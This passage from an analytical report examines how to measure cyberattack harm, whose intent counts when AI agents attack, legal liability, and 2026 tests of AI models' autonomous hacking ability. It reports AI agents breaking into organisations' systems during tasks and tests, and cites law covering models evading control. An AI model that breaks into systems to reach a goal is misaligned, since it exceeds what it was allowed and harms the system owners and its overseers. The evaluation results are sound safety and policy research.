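On these numbers, the leak does as much harm as 25 of the deaths. Some experts in Geneva thought comparing psychological harm with deaths in this way wouldn't work. Others may find it a useful correction to counting only deaths. The result depends heavily on guesses. If only one in ten of those people has anything as bad as an anxiety disorder, the total falls to 37.5. DALYs also cover only health, so stolen savings don't count unless losing them makes someone ill.

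### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

The strongest measurements of physical harm come from hospitals. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied what happens to patients when ransomware locks a hospital out of its own systems. Such an attack could kill patients, but a week with less treatment might also do little harm. As McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay noted in an earlier working paper of the same name, health economists have often found that hospitals give patients more treatment than helps them.

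They began with a database of 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. They then linked these hospitals to insurance claims from the traditional part of Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65.

Attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural than others, so a simple comparison could mistake these differences for effects of the attack. But McGlave and colleagues found nothing that consistently predicted the timing of attacks among these hospitals. Hospitals attacked later are therefore a good comparison group, and the appendix to the published *Hacked to Pieces?* uses those whose own attack was at least five weeks away.

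Patient numbers at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the study abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. These patients are a good group to study because the attack can't have affected who was admitted.

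The increase in deaths looks smaller in absolute numbers than in percentages. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital was "still a really unlikely event". SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication reporting on an earlier version of the study, said that about three in 100 Medicare patients died normally and about four in 100 during an attack. That came to between 42 and 67 extra deaths from 2016 to 2021, but the true total is probably higher because the study covered only Medicare patients.

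If those deaths are spread over all 74 attacks, the average is less than one per attack. No single hospital could detect that, and journalists would not report it. No one can say which patients the attacks killed, because each might have died anyway. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing deaths among many patients with the number normally expected, which is a good argument for the public health approach.

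The disruption also spread beyond the hospitals attacked. Only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack in those six years, but McGlave and colleagues estimated that one in four local hospital markets were affected. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, apparently without a rise in deaths among their own patients. Taking in displaced patients may be harder where the next hospital is far away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found similar falls in first-week admissions at rural hospitals (14.7%) and urban ones (16.9%), but the harm to patients may still have differed.

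### How unevenly the harm falls

Hospital records capture little of the harm from fraud, blackmail or identity theft, so researchers have to ask the victims. *Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime*, a study from the Australian Institute of Criminology, used a 2023 national survey to score 17 common types of cybercrime by how often victims reported harms and how severe those harms were. The survey asked about 34 possible practical, health, social, financial and legal harms.

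Just 10.9% of victims accounted for 57.7% of the harm, so the average victim in that group bore about 11 times as much harm as the average victim outside it. Many in the group were repeat victims of several types of cybercrime. Counting victims would give the same weight to someone who cancelled a bank card as to someone who lost their savings and then had their identity stolen.

The researchers checked the index against crime reporting and found that people with higher scores were more likely to have reported the crime to the police or the government's reporting service. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since people also report crimes for other reasons, such as to satisfy a bank. Because the index scores types of crime, it may also understate how much harm varies among victims of the same crime.

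### A baseline for the cost of cybercrime

Money is the only common unit available for measuring harm worldwide. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines 27 estimates to provide a baseline for assessing risks from AI. Existing estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. The paper's own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It consists of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses and institutions, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

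The business figure shows how much of this is judgement. It starts from a British government survey in which 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. At $1.28 to the pound, that is:

0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 × 1.28 ≈ $727 per business

Lukosiute and colleagues then multiplied by 3 to allow for incidents other than the worst one, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to get from the British economy to the world's:

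$727 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

They rounded this to $200 billion, and they make clear that the multiplier of 3 is a guess. If only each business's worst attack cost anything, the total would be about $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected business reports each year cost as much as its worst one, the total would be about $1.2 trillion.

The figure for individuals has a different weakness. It comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that covered only six types of crime, so Lukosiute and colleagues had to scale it up. They report that these six types made up 14% of cybercrime in 2024, but their calculation uses 30%, the share from several years earlier. Using 14% would raise losses to individuals from roughly $200 billion to about $444 billion. The overall total would still fall within their interval, which supports using such a wide one.

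The estimate leaves out most of the harms described above. Lukosiute and colleagues excluded deaths, psychological trauma, lost trust, lost business and the suffering of people forced by criminal gangs to work in scam centres. They think the unquantified harms may well exceed the costs they counted. The estimate also includes spending on defence, so "damages" would rise if companies bought more security out of fear of AI, even if the number of successful attacks didn't increase.

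### Why harm from AI needs a baseline

If a gang steals $1 million using phishing emails written by a chatbot, but would have stolen $900,000 with emails it wrote itself, the harm due to AI is $100,000. To estimate this for the whole world, researchers need to know how much harm there would have been without AI, and they usually start from a baseline.

Interpreting damage thresholds also requires an estimate of what cybercrime already costs each year. Some AI companies have said that they would treat damage above a certain amount as catastrophic, and $100 billion is a common reference point. That would be a 20% increase if cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 100% increase if it costs $100 billion, and a 10% increase if it costs $1 trillion. Any forecast of the damage that AI will add depends on the same estimate.

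The baseline is so uncertain, with an interval $900 billion wide, that an extra $100 billion would not be noticeable. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that they could not detect gradual increases from AI in the totals. The baseline also doesn't come entirely from before AI, because the survey of individuals dates from 2020 but the survey of businesses dates from 2025, when criminals already had access to capable chatbots.

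A flat trend is just as hard to interpret. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* found that harm to individual victims held steady that year. That could mean AI made little difference, or that it helped attackers and defenders about equally.

Better reporting would make harm from cyberattacks easier to measure. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* recommends that the United States require consistent measures of impact in incident reports and make one federal body responsible for publishing the results. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest also tracking narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in the number of people that fraud operations employ, and asking a standing panel of experts to interpret the evidence together.

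Narrower baselines may also be more useful than a global one. The hospital researchers could detect the rise in deaths because they knew how many patients there were, how many normally die and which hospitals had suffered an attack. A similar study of AI-enabled attacks would also need a record of which attacks used AI, which the University of Maryland's database lacks.

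## Whose intent counts when an AI system carries out the attack?

At the Geneva meeting in 2023, the CyberPeace Institute asked experts how relevant the "intentional use of digital technologies" was to its definition. The experts objected to making harm depend on intent, because a person may suffer the same injury from an accident, a rogue AI, criminal negligence or a deliberate attack, and a deliberate attack can do unintended harm. They also said that intent is hard to show empirically and may come to light only months later, and that some attackers may mean to prevent a greater harm.

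The attack on Viasat's modems in February 2022 illustrates the delay. At the end of March, a security company noticed similarities between the malware and an earlier campaign that others had traced to the Russian government. The European Union, the United States and several other governments blamed Russian military intelligence on 10 May, nearly eleven weeks after the attack. Knowing who was responsible still didn't settle whether the attackers had meant to cut off civilians or only the Ukrainian armed forces.

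The Institute accepted most of the objections. It decided to measure harm without considering intent, but to record intent where it could, because intent helps to explain how an attack happened and matters for prevention and legal accountability. This seems right, although recording intent only "where it is available" could bias later analysis. Investigators probably learn most about intent in cases that lead to a trial or a government statement, and those are likely to be the more harmful cases. An analyst who dropped every incident with unknown intent could therefore overrepresent harmful attacks.

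### What "autonomous action" covers

The Institute's definition of cyber violence includes "autonomous action" by digital technologies. The only explanation is a footnote, "Such as Artificial Intelligence," which doesn't specify how much a program must do by itself. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, needs no AI, and no human direction after its release.

The categories also overlap. If a criminal tells an AI agent to rob a bank and the agent does so unsupervised, the robbery is both a purposeful use and an autonomous action. The incident counts as harm either way, but an analyst who files it under "autonomous action" may overlook the criminal when explaining it. It would be better to record how much the system did unsupervised separately from what anyone intended.

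The phrase also fits awkwardly with the Institute's definition of a cyberattack, which requires a threat actor with an intention, such as disrupting or spying on a system. If an AI agent damages a company's systems and no human wanted that, the Institute's definitions could make this cyber violence but not a cyberattack, unless the agent is the threat actor and has the intention. The Institute doesn't say whether an AI system can be a threat actor or have an intention.

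### Intending the attack and intending the harm

Coupland's claim that intent is necessary concerns an intent to use force, whereas the Institute's version requires an intent to cause the impact. For a cyberattack, the equivalent of using force is deliberately breaking into, disrupting or manipulating a system, and the two versions give different answers in some ordinary cases:

| Case | Did anyone intend an attack? | Did anyone intend the harm? |
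|---|---|---|
| A gang locks a hospital's files, counting on danger to patients to force a payment | Yes | Yes |
| A gang locks a hospital's files for money and a patient dies, which the gang did not want | Yes | No |
| A careless administrator publishes patients' records | No | No |
| A hospital's computers fail after a faulty update, although everyone took reasonable care | No | No |

The second case is like that of the pilot who bombs a depot and unintentionally kills the people next door. Only Coupland's version can explain the death.

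Negligence and accident are harder to classify by intent. Coupland can exclude both by definition, but the Institute counts negligent use as cyber violence. The Institute also states that if one of the determinants does not exist, "there can be no impact." For cyber violence as the Institute defines it, this is false on either reading. It seems more accurate to treat intent as something that can make harm more likely or more severe.

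Victims can also be negligent. In the Vastaamo case, someone deliberately stole records that the company had failed to protect properly. In the model, the company's failure counts as part of vulnerability, and the thief's intent still explains the theft. The model is harder to apply when negligence starts the event, as when a company gives an AI agent broad internet access and too few limits.

Philosophers disagree about whether violence requires intent. Finlay (2017), in *The Concept of Violence in International Theory*, describes two broad views. Johan Galtung counted avoidable deprivation as "structural violence" even when nobody in particular causes it, and John Harris argued that failing to help people in desperate need can be violence. Finlay thinks such views lose what is distinctive about violence, and that violence requires two intentions. The attacker must intend to inflict destructive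 harm, and must also choose a technique in order to stop the target from escaping or defending itself.

An AI agent may seem to have Finlay's intention to defeat the target's defences without the intention to inflict destructive harm. For example, an agent looking for a file may choose a technique because it gets past a company's defences, without aiming to destroy anything. Finlay's definition wouldn't count this as violence in any case, because it covers only human agents. The Institute's "autonomous action" is closer to Galtung's view. A definition that broad causes few problems if the purpose is only to count harm.

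### The person, the organisation and the agent

When someone fires a rifle, the same person usually intends the act and carries it out. An attack by an AI agent can involve a person who gives an instruction, an organisation that deploys the system, and the agent, which works out the steps. The intent might belong to any of them.

If a person tells an AI agent to attack, the person's intent is the obvious one to count. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank intends the break-in, however independently the agent carries it out. But an instruction can also be harmless or vague. Someone who asks an agent to find a competitor's prices may not have considered that the agent might steal them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of scenarios in which an AI agent directs a crime, finds a "clear responsibility gap" in them.

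An organisation may have intended something that no single employee intended. Courts already attribute intentions to companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes "composite liability", in which a court establishes a company's intent from the collective conduct and knowledge of its employees, even if none of them is culpable. Suppose one engineer knows that an agent can reach the internet, another knows that it tends to attack whatever blocks it, and a manager approves the test. Their combined knowledge is arguably enough for the company to expect a break-in, even though none of them knows enough individually.

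Lawyers also recognise oblique intent, which covers results that someone foresees as practically certain but doesn't want. This would cover a developer who releases an agent knowing that it will almost certainly break into other people's systems. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses oblique intent as a way to attribute intent to an AI system's developers. It also criticises an argument in the European Union's AI Act as circular because the argument treats a developer as intending whatever was foreseeable. If every foreseeable result counted as intended, intent would no longer distinguish a malicious developer from a careless one.

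The agent's intent is the best one to use when the agent was given a harmless task and chose the attack as a way to complete it. This is no longer hypothetical, as AI models have entered real organisations' systems during tests. An analyst who considered only human intent in such a case would write "none" and miss the most useful explanation of why the agent attacked one server and ignored the others. The analyst could instead record what the person asked for, what the organisation knew and allowed, and what the agent was pursuing. Any entry could be "unknown", and the analyst would not have to fill it in from another.

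### Can an AI system intend anything?

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that AI agents, at least those that existed then, do not have intentions in the way humans do. The best argument for this view is probably that a system can act towards a result without intending it, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees. A person who intends something usually understands what they are doing, could have decided against it and can be asked to justify it. On this view, an AI agent's apparent goals belong to whoever trained or instructed it.

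The opposing view is that whether a system has an intention depends on how it behaves and what explains its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a system if doing so reliably predicts what it will do. This works much better for an AI agent than for a thermostat, because an agent may try a password, look for a flaw when the password fails, and stop once it has the file. That sequence would be hard to predict without assuming that the agent's goal was to get the file.

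*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. Treating a system's conduct as intentional wouldn't make the system a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the argument, legal status is a separate question from how the law assigns intent and responsibility.

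*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) extends the claim to simpler systems. Model-free agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without building a model of the world to plan with. The paper compares them to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, automatic human thinking. People do many things on purpose without deliberating, so a lack of explicit planning doesn't by itself rule out intention.

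Whether investigators can find an intention inside an AI system depends on how engineers built it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts some older agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions written explicitly into their software, with agents that learn from data. An investigator can look up the explicit intentions but has to assess a learning agent's intentions from what it does.

A simple version of such an assessment compares how often an agent brought something about with how often it could have:

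score = (actual rate − lowest possible rate) / (highest possible rate − lowest possible rate)

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to fetch a file. The agent could always avoid breaking into a server, so its lowest possible break-in rate is 0. With its skills, it could break in at most 90% of the time. If it breaks in on 81% of test runs, its score is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9, close to what one would expect from an agent trying to break in. If it breaks in on 9% of runs, its score is 0.1, and the break-ins look more like accidents.

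A high score doesn't show whether the break-in was the agent's goal, a means to it or a side effect. The investigator could test this by putting the file where the agent can get it without breaking in, then running the agent again. If the break-ins stop, they were probably a means of getting the file. Investigators can't repeat a human attacker's decision in this way, so an AI agent's intent may in some respects be easier to study than a person's. But the method requires a copy of the agent and a realistic reconstruction of the situation, and the victim of a criminal attack will often have neither.

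The behavioural view is good enough for the intent, means and vulnerability model, which is meant to explain why some attacks do more harm than others. What an agent pursues can affect how much harm an attack does, whether or not the agent understands anything. The sceptics' argument matters more for blame and punishment.

### How MIT's researchers and California handle intent

Two working schemes had to deal with intent without waiting for philosophers to agree. One is a database of AI risks from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 descriptions of risks, which by the March 2026 version came from 74 documents. They coded each one, where they had enough information, by three characteristics:

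- entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk;
- intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal;
- timing: whether the risk occurs before or after developers deploy the system.

Each characteristic also has an "other" category, for unclear cases and for risks that arise from humans and AI systems together.

The definition of intent is clever because it refers only to a goal and an expected outcome, so someone classifying an incident can apply it to an AI system without deciding whether the system has a mind. It also covers harm that an attacker expects but doesn't seek. A gang that expects patients to suffer but cares only about the ransom would count as causing that suffering intentionally.

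The definition doesn't specify who has to expect the outcome. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone has intentionally programmed to deceive people. The intention there is the programmer's, even if the person classifying the risk records the AI system as its cause. A label of "AI, intentional" could therefore mean that either the system or its designer was pursuing the harmful outcome.

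The documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. About three in five of the risks attributed to humans were intentional, compared with about one in five of those attributed to AI systems. Risks that humans caused intentionally made up about 23% of the total, and risks that AI systems caused intentionally after deployment made up 5%.

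These percentages measure what people have written about, so they can't show how often an AI system will cause harm intentionally. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it and did not assess likelihood or severity. They also haven't tested whether outside coders would assign the same labels.

The same scheme has also been useful for classifying real events, but the results need similar care. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* reports that an AI classifier tagged about half of all reported incidents as intentionally caused. The classifier agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the incident reports are voluntary, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was generating deepfake videos. A figure dominated by deepfakes and fraud is a poor guide to the share of cyberattacks that were intentional.

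The other scheme is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging in certain conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

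That conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The comparison with a human avoids having to decide whether an AI system can commit a crime. Intent still matters, because whether a killing is murder normally depends on the killer's state of mind, so someone applying the law would have to imagine what a human in the AI system's place would have intended. The law makes no such comparison for cyberattacks, and its list of definitions doesn't include the word. If a cyberattack requires an intention to disrupt or spy, as the CyberPeace Institute's definition does, it is again unclear who must have that intention.

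The law also distinguishes between attacks by whether a person supervises the model, which produces some odd results. It specifically covers a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, but has no matching provision for a model that helps a person carry out a cyberattack. The table shows how the law would treat three invented attacks. The last column assumes that the damage is large enough.

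| Attack | CyberPeace Institute's definition | MIT scheme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs an AI system at every step | Purposeful use | Human, intentional | Probably not covered, if the criminal's supervision counts as meaningful |
| A criminal gives one instruction and leaves | Purposeful use and autonomous action | Human or other, intentional | Probably covered |
| A company's agent breaks in during a harmless task | Autonomous action, and perhaps negligent use | AI; intentional or not, depending on whose expectation counts | Probably covered |

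SB 53 would therefore treat the second and third attacks alike, although a human intended only one of them. That is defensible in a law about what developers must prepare for, since preventing either one requires similar safeguards on the model, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to punish. The size threshold is also high, so an agent that broke into a hospital and did $5 million of damage without injuring anyone would not meet this definition.

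### What deterrence can do, and what could replace it

Sanctions and prosecution work on people who can foresee a penalty and want to avoid it. In May 2022, the United States and European countries blamed Russia for the Viasat attack and imposed sanctions on it in the same week. Finnish prosecutors charged a man with extortion and other crimes over the Vastaamo records. Both responses were aimed at someone who had made a choice, though neither undoes the harm and it is hard to know whether either prevented another attack.

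Autonomous attacks weaken this approach. United Nations members have agreed on a norm that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". A government whose AI agent shut down a foreign power grid could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had not intended the shutdown.

Criminal law has the same difficulty, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). Some legal experts expect criminal investigations of autonomous break-ins to face an extremely high burden without evidence that developers designed the models to hack (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). By mid-October 2026, nobody had filed criminal charges against OpenAI over break-ins by its agents (Mills 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to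 1986 Law*). Two US senators had introduced a bill to extend the main federal hacking law to the operators of AI agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026) describes a wider debate that also includes consumer-protection rules and entirely new federal laws.

Ayres and Balkin propose judging conduct by objective standards. A court would ask whether a company had taken reasonable care, and wouldn't need to determine what the company or its AI agent intended. This removes a loophole, since a law that depended on intention might protect anyone who let an AI program do the harmful part. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker quotes, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner doesn't want anyone to get hurt but is still responsible for keeping the cage locked.

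The Vastaamo case shows that the law can already work this way. Prosecutors charged the alleged attacker, but a court also gave the company's former chief executive a three-month suspended sentence for failing to meet data-protection duties, without needing proof that he wanted the records to leak. An appeal may since have changed that outcome.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* outlines duties for each party. Developers could be required to ensure their agents follow the law, and users could be required to avoid illegal agents. Deployers could face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful. This gives companies a reason to look for dangers that a court might not have expected them to find, but it could also discourage them from deploying useful and reasonably safe agents, particularly if the possible damages are too large to insure.

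Another option is to act on the agent directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. If this worked, it would change intent more directly than anything available for humans, because developers can retrain an agent, while a criminal can only be threatened or persuaded. Punishing the agent makes less sense. A system with no money cannot pay a fine, and nobody has shown that punishing one agent would make another behave better.

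Objective standards can't replace intent everywhere. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* points out that intent sometimes determines whether an act is wrong, as well as how severely to punish it. A security tester and a thief may use the same tool on the same flaw, but they differ in what they have permission to do and what they plan to do next. A law that ignored intent would have to rely entirely on permission, so it would treat a tester who honestly mistook the limits of a test the same as a thief.

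These duties also depend on finding someone who owes them. If an anonymous user runs a freely downloadable model on a rented server, there may be no deployer to sue and no developer who can still switch the agent off. Prevention then has to address means or vulnerability, by limiting what the agent can do or making its targets harder to harm.

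## How does AI change the means available to attackers?

Limiting an attacker's means can involve limiting what a tool can do or who has it, which Coupland's original list listed separately. For AI, the first corresponds to a model's capability, meaning how difficult an attack it can carry out or assist, and the second to access, meaning who can use that capability. Capability rose sharply in 2026. Access is harder to describe because the companies with the strongest models restrict their use for hacking, while weaker models that anyone can download are only months behind.

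### From training to use

Coupland's stages of design, production, transfer and use correspond to training, release, access and use for an AI model. Training largely determines what a model can do, while decisions about release and access determine how many people can use it. Coupland noted that during the Cold War, small arms reached many untrained and undisciplined users, and that automatic fire made the effects worse. AI could similarly worsen the effects of attacks if models become more powerful and more widespread at the same time.

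The comparison is weakest at the production stage. A factory has to make every rifle, whereas a developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing. Most of the cost comes later, in the computing power for each attack. The machete killings Coupland describes needed many willing attackers, but one person can run a thousand AI agents without recruiting anyone. The number of people with access is therefore a poor guide to the number of possible attacks.

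A model's capability is also less fixed than a rifle's. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview from the American company Anthropic. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of that model completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Models also tend to do better when the user pays for more computing power.

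The same model can offer different capabilities to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An analyst would therefore need to count the people with access to each level of capability separately, because a single count of "AI users" would be misleading.

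AI models' attack skills seem to be largely a by-product of making the models better at programming and at working alone. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and attributes any such skills to general improvement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same trend across the industry. Developers may find it hard to leave these skills out of a good general model, and may not want to, because defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws.

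### Five levels of operational capacity

A common scale for attackers' means comes from research on preventing the theft of AI models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes roughly what an attacker can put into one operation.

| Level | Kind of operation | Approximate resources |
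|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
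| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels apply to operations, so a powerful state can carry out an OC2 attack if it thinks the target isn't worth more effort. Besides staff and money, the means at the higher levels include infrastructure built up in advance, and at the top two they also include state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

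AI mainly replaces skilled labour, so it could move an attacker up the scale in some respects but not in others. An amateur whose AI agent does several weeks of expert work in a day has the labour of an OC2 or OC3 operation, but still has no informant inside the target, no team to launder the proceeds and no government to prevent an arrest. AI therefore seems most likely to help attackers at the lower levels with attacks that depend on technical work alone.

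Attackers at the higher levels can use AI too, and they can afford far more computing power, so the gap in capability between an amateur and a state may not shrink much even if both can do more damage than before. The scale could also go out of date, because a $10,000 budget buys much more technical work in 2026 than it did in 2024. A company that prepared for OC2 attackers two years ago may not be prepared for what OC2 attackers can do now.

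### What tests of AI models found in 2026

AISI estimates how long each of its cyber tasks would take a human expert, and then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It limits the amount of text each model can process, so that results are comparable over time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year:

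2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did better than even the faster trend predicted. It is unclear by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of its tasks but had few timings for those six, so the length of the hardest tasks is partly guesswork.

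Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the argument that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but they are weak evidence against its capabilities. If two companies reached the same level within weeks, access to that level probably depends on more than one company's decisions.

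Short tasks test individual skills, but an attacker has to combine them. To test this, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through alone. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. However, the network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately included a way through it.

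*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results from AISI's next range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

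At $168 a run, an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for five runs, but these runs don't show that an amateur could break into five real companies. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

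GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it reliably beats this particular network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But repeating the test on one network doesn't show how the model would do on others, where its success rate could be much lower. Attackers who give the model more time or better tools could also have more success, and AISI described its results as a minimum.

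Tests on real products partly address this problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation by Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI. In one set of tests, Irregular gave the model goals against current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Its success rate was 63% on challenges Irregular had labelled easy, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, so the labels are not a very good guide to what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

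Irregular also tested whether the models could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws. AISI's results don't measure evasion because its test network had no security team. A model could therefore improve greatly on that network and still get caught on a well-monitored one.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence includes attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, but experts led those assessments, so they are weaker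 evidence of what the model can do alone.

Irregular, by contrast, found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. AISI thought its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating. The three may mean different things by "hardened", since a network can follow good security practice and still be easier to attack than the best-protected systems. It seems safest to conclude that the best models can defeat good ordinary defences in tests, but that nobody has shown they can reliably defeat the strongest ones.

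Anthropic reports similar results, although it was testing its own products. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the company's strongest models yet for cyber tasks, matching or beating Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This difference matters for safeguards because a defender often only needs to find a flaw in order to repair it, whereas an attacker has to exploit it.

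These tests measure what models can do rather than uplift, which is how much more attackers can achieve with AI than without it. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing similar attackers with and without a model. Risk modellers such as the French non-profit SaferAI have to estimate it from less direct evidence.

### HAWK and the price of expertise

A result from July 2026 is relevant to the supply of expertise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a faster way to break HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Several copies of the model worked together, reading earlier research and running experiments. A researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography gave occasional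 guidance, mostly about managing the project.

The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38:

2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

The attack takes about 67 million times less computation than people had thought. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. The result is evidence of capability and should not be counted as a cyberattack or as harm.

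On the RAND scale, $100,000 is too expensive for OC2 but well within an OC3 budget. Mathematical research of this kind would normally suggest a state agency or a university department, but a criminal syndicate might now be able to buy it if it could get access to a similar model without safeguards. The figure may understate the cost, however, because it covers only a successful attempt, and an attacker might pay for several failures first.

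Anthropic published a second result at the same time, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. This attack needs too much data to be practical. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considered the two results very different in quality. The HAWK attack was also easier to check because it could be run from start to finish, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which the model had produced in a week. Attackers have an advantage in checking results, since they can usually find out whether an attack works by trying it.

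### What companies see of actual use

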